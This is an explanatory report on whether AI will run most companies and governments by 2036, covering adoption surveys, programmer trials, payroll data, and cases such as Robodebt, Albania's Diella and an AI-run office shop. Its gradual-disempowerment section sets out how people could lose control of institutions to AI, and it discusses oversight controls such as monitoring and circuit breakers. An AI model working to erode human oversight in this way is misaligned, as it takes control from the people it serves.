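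Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about, for example, their bail or insurance. Most used statistical formulas that were decades old. They attribute this largely to caution about complicated models. But institutions may also have kept the old formulas because newer ones predicted little better, in which case the example is weaker evidence of how long institutions would resist a large improvement.

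*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) illustrates the last stage with air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Better equipment has long existed, so better AI alone wouldn't solve the problem.

### Who stays in control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of AI and to spend more and more of their work specifying what it should do and supervising it. They don't expect people to approve every action, and they concede that such approval tends to become automatic, or that companies that insist on it lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer audits, monitoring, restricted access, and "circuit breakers" that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They expect companies to want these controls because poorly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes.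 Their analysis excludes military AI.

Competition could remove other safeguards for the same reason it removes case-by-case approval. But even if people kept all of these safeguards, AI could still orchestrate a good deal. For example, a company's AI might sign most contracts without anyone's approval, while auditors review a sample each quarter and a director can switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that people control this company. Yet if AI allocated over half of company and government spending in this way, it would meet the strong forecast's threshold for money. The two sides may therefore disagree more about whether to call this arrangement human control than about what institutions will look like.

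Their confidence that people can control AI also depends on a prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If this prediction is wrong, AI will be harder to supervise, though institutions could still be slow to adopt it.

### Their most recent statements

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their timescale, but they have paid more attention to AI that automates AI research. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to such automation, but they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if the automation happened. In July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some future discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan said that adaptation,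 the slowest stage, takes decades and had not really started even in software engineering.

Narayanan's newest evidence is about reliability. A company can hand over 70% of its invoices to an agent that always succeeds on the same 70%, but when the agent's failures are unpredictable, someone has to check every invoice. Narayanan's team measured consistency and three other aspects of reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose only five or ten percentage points. This fits what METR and OpenAI found about agents' performance at high success rates, and it would slow the automation of tasks that a company wants to stop supervising.

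In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divides office work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes checking it and being accountable for it. He puts each part at about a third of the work and thinks AI has so far compressed only the second. His examples from the job market are less consistent. In 2025 he and Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in a 2026 talk he said translators' employment was more or less stable.

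On 10 November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with their colleague Rishi Bommasani, announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of those effects more than AI's abilities do. They also plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

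### Reasons AI could spread faster

AI reaches people through computers, phones and internet connections that they already have. Electricity had no such network, and nobody could use a motor without a supply of power. If AI skipped the first two decades of electrification and needed only as long as motors took to go from under 5% of factory power to about half, it would reach the halfway point around 2043 instead of 2061. That is still after 2036, but much closer to it.

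Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people don't necessarily use a technology once they have access to it. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. They conclude that instant access has probably sped up diffusion only slightly. But they also report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a software update increased use without anyone having to change their habits. Some of what looks like slow human adaptation may therefore be the result of awkward design, though other obstacles, such as a hospital's rules about who may prescribe a drug, won't change so easily.

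An AI agent can help with its own installation, while a dynamo could not redesign a factory. The agent can read a company's manuals, write the code that connects it to old databases, and interview staff about unwritten procedures. This would reduce the cost of adapting AI to each workplace, a cost that badly hurt expert systems. Factory owners who waited for their buildings to wear out also faced a physical obstacle that most offices don't.

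Scott Alexander of the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he treats recursive self-improvement as a central point of disagreement and was surprised that they barely mentioned it. They answered that the main obstacles lie outside the AI, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. The argument is good for drugs but weaker for a purchasing department, which could try out a new procedure in a month.

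New organisations might also replace old ones. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion, suggested that companies built around AI from the start could use it to replace much more human judgment than established companies can. They would have no old departments to reorganise. But they would have to grow very quickly. If such companies had 1% of a market at the end of 2026 and doubled their share every two years, they would pass half in early 2038. If they doubled it every 18 months, they would pass half in mid-2035.

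Competition can do this only where customers can switch. A start-up can take business from an insurer, perhaps after getting a licence, but it can't take over a tax office's role or a school authority's legal duties to pupils. The strong forecast includes public agencies, which would have to change from within.

### What both sides accept

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*. Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply.

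Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, though *AI 2027* adds that it might stop being normal somewhat earlier. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks gradually as they become convinced that AI is reliable. People whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to move to others. Both sides also agree that if people built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Such a system could learn new work as quickly as a person, so adopting it could be more like hiring a recruit than like installing a motor that needs a different building.

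So the disagreement is mostly about when strong AGI will arrive and how people could build it. At the time of the statement, the median dates for its arrival were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace of development. They don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory by training larger models. They expect people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

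If strong AGI arrives on Larsen's median date, three years will remain before the end of 2036, and if it arrives on Lifland's, one year will remain. Even someone who accepts these dates can expect AI to run most of society by then only if they also expect institutions to hand over authority very quickly after strong AGI arrives, or AI to take it.

Both sides also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including technology companies and government decisions. *AI 2027* says that handing over important decisions might make sense later, after rigorous proof that the AI is safe. Institutions may ignore this advice, so someone can predict that AI will take control without recommending it.

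### What the adoption record shows about ten years

To reorganise institutions by the end of 2036, AI would have to spread almost three times as fast as electricity did in factories, counting from ChatGPT's release. That would be difficult, but the historical record doesn't rule it out. Newer technologies have spread faster than older ones, AI needs less new equipment in the places that use it, and offices are easier to rearrange than factories. The record makes a date after 2036 more likely for ordinary AI, but it is much weaker evidence about strong AGI, because no earlier technology could learn a job by itself.

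The adoption record also covers only how long technologies took to come into use, while the strong forecast is that AI will be given authority. Motors, telephones and steel mills could not make decisions, so their history doesn't show how institutions choose whether to give a technology the power to decide. Institutions probably have to reorganise around a technology before they let it run them, since a company that can't yet use AI for its invoices is unlikely to let it set the budget. If so, adoption times give a rough minimum for how long the transfer of authority would take.

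This argument does not depend on an AI winter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep improving quickly, so they think it odd that GPT-5's disappointing release in 2025 won them new supporters. Narayanan has also discussed a crash as a separate possibility. In the Capitalisn't podcast episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, he described a bubble that bursts while people go on to put AI to productive use over the next couple of decades.

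The case for slow adoption and the argument from AI winters overlap, so it would be wrong to lower a forecast by the full amount for each. If institutions would need until 2045 to adapt, a winter from 2029 to 2035 would not change whether AI runs most of them in 2036. A winter would most change the forecasts of people who expect fast adoption.

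## Surveys and experiments in workplaces: how much AI has changed so far

By the autumn of 2026, employers had had nearly four years to adapt to ChatGPT. In that time, people adopted AI far faster than factory owners had adopted electric motors, but they mostly used it to help with the jobs they already had. Researchers have looked for bigger changes in surveys of firms, payroll records and experiments on programmers.

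### How many people and firms use AI

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, roughly a tenth of the world's population. That figure includes people doing homework and planning holidays, so it is a poor measure of how employers use AI.

The best figures on American employers come from the Census Bureau, which regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The question used to be about using AI "in producing goods or services", and the share of firms saying yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, an economic research group in Washington. In November the bureau broadened the question to "any business function", which also covers work such as marketing and accounts, and 17.3% said yes.

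The share had been rising by about a quarter of a percentage point a month under the old question. Two more months at that pace would have added half a point, so nearly seven points of the jump probably came from the new wording. A chart that joins the two series would wrongly show those points as growth in adoption.

Reported AI use has grown slowly under the new question. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that only firms with at least 20 employees clearly increased their use. By early May the share was 19.8%. If it kept rising by about five points a year, as it had since November, half of American firms would be using AI in mid-2032. Technologies often spread fastest midway through their adoption, so the date could well be earlier. But the threshold for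 use is very low, because a firm can count as a user if one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot.

AI use also varies widely by industry. In May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with around 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026). Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but the figure was 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

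Other surveys from the same months give far higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. In the United States, 78% said their firm used some kind of AI, according to *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. These executives could count older uses, such as analysing data with machine learning. The Census Bureau's figure is also unweighted, so it counts a corner shop the same as a bank, and there are many more corner shops.

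Half of all workers at small American businesses use AI at work, according to a survey of workers reported in MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. But fewer than one in five firms with four or fewer employees tell the Census Bureau that they use it. Some managers may not know that their employees use AI, since 19% of the workers said that adoption had come mostly from employees trying out tools on their own.

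Suppose 30 of an insurer's 100 employees use a chatbot to polish their emails. A survey of workers would find 30% adoption. A survey of firms would count the insurer as an adopter only if the manager who answered knew about this use and thought it mattered. A study of how the insurer handles claims would find no change. All three results would be correct, but the last is the most relevant to who runs the insurer.

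Surveys of workers have also been erratic. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites one in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. In another, daily use at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% of working-age adults in a year. Mint concluded that demand looked flimsy. The Census Bureau's figures have risen slightly since then, so adoption has probably not stalled, though it is certainly growing more slowly than AI's abilities.

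### Agents, pilots and profits

Large companies are adopting agents faster than small ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. At organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. No more than 12% of respondents said they were scaling up agents in any single business function, such as IT or human resources.

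While 80% of respondents said AI made them personally more productive, only 37% thought it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as the year before. Six percent credited AI with at least 5% of profit and also called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how they did some of their work, compared with a quarter of the other respondents.

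That fits the theory that a technology pays off only after firms reorganise around it. But profitable companies may also find it easier to afford a reorganisation, and a survey like this can't separate the two explanations. Managers are also guessing when they say how much profit AI produced, since they can't see what the company would have earned without it. (McKinsey sells advice on how to use AI, so it has an interest in the subject too.)

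The executives in *Firm Data on AI* were more downbeat. They reported that AI had no effect on productivity at 89% of their firms from 2023 to 2025. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, though 60% expected no effect.

People often quote a much harsher figure, that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Project NANDA, a group at MIT, published in July 2025. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use successfully. A tool counted as a success only if its users or executives thought it had made a marked difference to productivity or profit.

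So the 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded, which isn't obviously bad for new software. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organisations successfully adopting one. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and data collection ended in mid-2025, before most of the agents that companies now use were available. The 95% figure therefore can't support a claim about how many pilots fail in 2026.

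Small businesses also tend to use AI without depending on it. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 business owners who had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Only 18% of those using AI had agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most, so these shares may be too high for small businesses in general.

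### What happened when chance decided who could use AI

Programmers are the best group for studying how AI affects output, because they adopted it early and their work leaves detailed records. They are also bad at judging its effect on themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for METR that randomly assigned whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The tasks were on mature software projects that the programmers had worked on for an average of five years.

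The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

Random assignment makes this good evidence about those people, their own code and the tools of early 2025. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the best models' time horizons have grown at least sixteenfold since then.

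METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. This time AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for ten programmers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits (METR, 2026). A small slowdown is still possible for both groups, because the uncertainty ranges run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new recruits.

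METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some from taking part.

The missing tasks could hide a large effect. If AI halves the time a programmer needs for half of her work and makes no difference to the rest, it saves her a quarter of her working time. But if she submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no effect. This problem gets worse as AI improves, so the most reliable type of study becomes harder to run when its results would be most interesting.

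Surveys avoid this problem but bring back self-deception. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median worker claimed that AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because someone might use AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a day, even if nobody needed the chart very much. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

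### A company that set out to double its output

Studies of people's ordinary work can cover far more of it than a trial can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for checking before they become part of the product.

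The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. But some of the increase could have happened without AI, for example if everyone worked harder to meet the target.

He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes in output over the same months among coworkers whose use did not change. If an adopter's output rises by 40% while those coworkers' output rises by 10%, they attribute a rise of about 27% to AI (1.4 divided by 1.1). Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

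Developers chose when to start using AI, so the keenest may have changed other habits at the same time. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and both could be due to chance. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. It is fairly certain that there is a gain, but its size is still uncertain.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request nearly doubled in length. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer collections of code but by only 12% in those from before 2022, and the smaller increase may again be due to chance. This difference may help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, where the programmers worked on mature projects.

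He and his colleagues call their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The company was enthusiastic about AI and let developers use as much of it as they liked. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, which is more than many employers would pay.

### Why more code led to few more products

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software for customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced AI's effect through the later stages of development among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately.

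The study covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
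| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate how well AI's output at one stage can replace human effort at the next, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that it replaces it badly. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how much this matters. If *A* is AI's contribution and *H* is human effort, output is

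*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

With *A* and *H* both at 1, output is 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even if *A* becomes infinite, output reaches only 1.26. Under these assumptions, a model that writes code ten times better would add almost nothing more.

But this limit applies only while people do the later work. If AI could also review the changes and manage the releases, *H* would rise too, and output could grow past the limit. The estimate therefore reflects how software companies were organised up to early 2026, and a company could avoid the limit by reorganising.

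Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. They found that the number of new apps had increased in most of them, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months had not increased in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

Their data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, which would never appear in an app store. The omission could be large, since 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

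An earlier study found a similarly large gap between the share of code AI writes and the increase in developers' output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on the work of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions (short, reusable pieces of a program) in the United States, but had raised the amount of code developers contributed online by only 3.6%.

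### Young workers and the payroll records

If AI were already doing most of some people's work, their employers should need fewer of them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such a drop in employment in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. Using data up to June 2026, they found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Older workers had no comparable gap.

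The 19% is the gap between young people's employment in exposed occupations and in less exposed ones, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Suppose employment in both groups started at 100. If the less exposed occupations grew to 110, a 19% gap would mean the exposed ones fell to about 89. If the less exposed occupations grew to 125, the exposed ones would be at about 101, which could have happened without anyone losing a job.

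Employers can also create such a gap without laying anyone off. Workers age out of the 22-to-25 group within four years, so the group soon empties at a firm that stops hiring graduates. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a survey in which small American businesses were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off.

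The gap has widened since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025. Critics objected to the finding immediately, according to Fortune (2026), although the paper's first version had tried to control for other economic shocks. Payroll records don't show why an employer stopped hiring.

Remote work is a plausible rival explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so they are also the easiest to do from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues. When those colleagues stay at home, training a beginner is harder, so a firm might prefer to hire someone who already knows the job. This would produce the same pattern, with fewer young people in computer-based jobs and little change for older workers, even if AI had no effect.

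If remote work is responsible, the gap should have begun in 2020, when people started working from home, and should be small in exposed occupations where they have returned to the office. If AI is responsible, the gap should grow as models improve and be largest where they can do most of a beginner's work. The gap is still widening, which fits AI somewhat better because the big move to remote work happened years ago. But firms may have taken years to change how they recruit, and both causes could be contributing.

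Employers' reports suggest AI has eliminated few jobs so far. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had reduced their total workforce over the past year. A year earlier, 32% had expected it to. Over 90% of the firms in *Firm Data on AI* reported no effect on employment from 2023 to 2025.

The unfulfilled forecasts are a reason to be careful with the latest one, in which 39% of McKinsey's respondents expect AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year. Firms seem to be better at predicting whether they will use AI than whether they will need fewer people because of it. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use by the end of June was in line with this.

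Payroll data stay more current than experimental results because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) and ADP now publish an update every month. But changes in payrolls lag behind changes in AI. A firm might take a year to trust an agent and another year to change its hiring, so the June 2026 figures may largely reflect the models of 2024 and 2025.

### Who makes the decisions

In workplaces, AI mostly gives advice or does work that people assign to it. In the Census Bureau's survey around the end of 2025, 66% of firms using AI said they used it only to help people with tasks. Among the firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. According to MH&L, 6% of AI users at small businesses said they used it to automate a whole sequence of work with little human involvement. In Goldman Sachs' survey of business owners, 42% of AI users used it for financial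 analysis and planning, up from 18% in 2024. This may influence how the owners spend their money, but they still control it.

AI has changed programming much more. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. If programmers only wrote code, this company would already have passed the threshold of AI doing over half of the work. But programmers also work out what to build and check whether it does what people need. None of these studies measures how much of their working time AI has replaced.

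AI also took on more of the code review at that company. Reviewers judge whether a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, is good enough to go into the product. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received any comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Towards the end, the company began letting software approve some changes automatically.

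This is a small case of AI making binding decisions. The company appears to have given AI this role mainly because its reviewers couldn't keep up, and the same pressure could arise wherever AI produces work faster than people can check it, such as insurance claims or planning applications. Programmers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, though this test would miss many faults.

People at the company still set the target, paid for the tools and decided which changes could skip human review. Code review is also unusually safe to delegate, because programmers can usually reverse a bad change quickly and with little effort, while an official who wrongly stops someone's benefits can't repair the harm so easily.

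## Case reports and laws: where AI has been given authority over decisions

The software company that stopped having people review every code change did so mainly because its programmers produced changes faster than their colleagues could read them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that similar pressure across companies and governments could leave people unable to steer either, even if no AI disobeys an instruction or tries to seize power. If this is right, AI could come to run institutions without anyone deciding that it should.

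### How people could lose control gradually

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why companies and governments serve people's interests, however imperfectly. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but companies and governments also need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want, so companies can profit by producing those things. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

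The argument then has four steps:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, including the work of making decisions.
2. Companies that keep people in those jobs lose business to companies that don't, and governments that keep them fall behind other governments.
3. Each replacement takes away some of people's leverage. A strike by workers whom nobody needs costs the employer nothing. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits can ignore its citizens more easily, as some oil-rich states do. Automated police don't refuse orders.
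4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that have grown rich by using AI can spend the money on lobbying against limits to it.

Elections might continue throughout, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant, and an oversight board would need more AI to check the answers. Some remedies could also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would still have money to spend, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

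The second step assumes that close human oversight puts a company at a disadvantage. Whether it does depends on how often the AI makes mistakes and what they cost. Suppose a buyer's check of an AI-written contract costs $20 and catches half of the bad ones, and a bad contract costs the company $5,000. If one contract in 100 is bad, the check saves $25 on average, so it is worth paying for. If one in 1,000 is bad, it saves only $2.50, and a company that drops it gains an advantage. At that rate, the check is worth keeping only if a bad contract costs more than $40,000. Liability therefore matters a great deal, because courts and regulators can raise the cost of a mistake by making companies pay for the harm.

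Another objection is that people can have economic power without working. A pensioner who owns shares receives dividends, spends them and votes at company meetings. If most people owned part of the AI economy, companies would still have to please them as customers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich this way, at least for a time, but expect them to have less and less say in economic decisions. Owning shares does seem to protect people's income better than their authority, because a shareholder can collect dividends from a company whose decisions she no longer understands.

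Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that in such scenarios each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and hardly anyone pushes back. He thinks this ignores how people have behaved before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the textile workers were. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge, because their laws and institutions differ so much.

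Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, so his examples are better evidence that people would resist than that they would succeed. But even if resistance eventually failed, a ten-year delay in half of the world's large economies would be enough to make the forecast for 2036 wrong.

Competition would put less pressure on public agencies than on companies to replace staff with AI, since a tax office has no rivals. A finance minister who wants to save money could still push the office to do it.

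### Benefit decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which predates today's language models, shows that even simple software can be given authority over people. From 2015, government software compared the fortnightly income that benefit claimants had reported with the annual income in their tax records. Where the two didn't match, it could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the average.

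Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Her average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200, the software would calculate that she was overpaid $400 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It would send her a demand for $5,200, though she owed nothing.

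By late 2016 the Robodebt scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Jones's *Fearful and forceless* reports a total of A$1.73 billion in debts raised against 433,000 people. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government that later took office referred to more than 500,000 victims. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, concluded that "removing the human element" had been a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

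People could overrule the software from the start. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected the averaging method when claimants appealed, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could accept it and keep sending notices to everyone else. The scheme ended only after a Federal Court case in late 2019. The government then settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) describes.

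The state therefore paid for the mistake, while the officials responsible faced much lighter consequences. An inquiry into public servants' conduct found seven current or former officials in breach of their obligations, with penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. In March 2026 the NACC, Australia's anti-corruption commission, found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the ombudsman examining the scheme in 2017, and the other had misled officials preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, according to a statement by Kate Chaney MP, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). The commission referred neither of them for criminal charges, Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports.

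Robodebt had several layers of human oversight, and officials weakened two of them by misleading the people in charge. The software made decisions that took effect without anyone examining the case. People who wanted to recover money set its goal, budget and method.

Human review didn't prevent great harm when the Dutch tax authority used software to screen applications for childcare benefit. From 2013 the software gave applications a risk score, and officials examined the high-scoring ones by hand. Lacking Dutch nationality could raise the score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials got no explanation of why the software had flagged a family, so they had little basis for using their authority to disagree with it. Officials then demanded years of benefits back from many parents over small errors, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

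The software was only partly to blame. Officials had interpreted the law to mean that a family could lose its whole benefit over a small error, and the courts upheld that interpretation for years. But the case is a warning about any rule that only requires a person to look at the file. The Dutch officials did look, after a high score from the software had already given them reason to suspect fraud.

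### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI system called Diella as a virtual minister for public procurement. Newspapers around the world reported it as the first AI member of a government. Rama said public tenders would become completely free of corruption, but he said he was not delegating final decisions to Diella, as El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports. He wanted it to process data and provide answers quickly.

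Diella started as a chatbot that helped people use government services online. The decree that supposedly made it a minister made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul that part of the decree, and the court rejected their request on 8 October 2026.

The court published its reasons a month later. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality, cannot act independently and does not belong to the Council of Ministers. The judges wrote that using a technological tool cannot create or transfer public power, so the official who holds the power remains answerable for everything done with the tool. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court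 called for human oversight and for a way to suspend such a system if someone might have manipulated its data.

The court rejected the case because of limits on its jurisdiction and never decided whether Diella's appointment was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Still, by the court's description, Diella helps with assigned work and has no authority of its own, so it is a minister only in name.

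The people who ran Diella had more power than it did. In December 2025 prosecutors placed the director of the state agency behind it, and her deputy, under house arrest. They accuse the two women of steering contracts to companies close to them and of using intimidation to keep competitors out, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*. The accusations concern the agency's contracts rather than Diella's advice, but they show a weakness in Rama's argument that Diella can't favour its cousins because it has none. Whoever writes the conditions of a tender, or supplies the data, can influence the result before any software assesses the bids.

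### An office shop and a Medicare trial

Anthropic has given a language model something closer to real control, but only over a very small business. For about a month in 2025, one of its Claude models ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model chose what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a partner company, did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts and for a while told them to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Newer models did better in a second trial, but customers could still talk them into bad deals.

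That counts as orchestration on a tiny scale, because the model allocated money without getting approval each time. Anthropic could allow this because it lost a few hundred dollars and could close the shop at any time. No company can test an AI chief executive for so little money. The 2025 models are also too old to show how well a current one would do.

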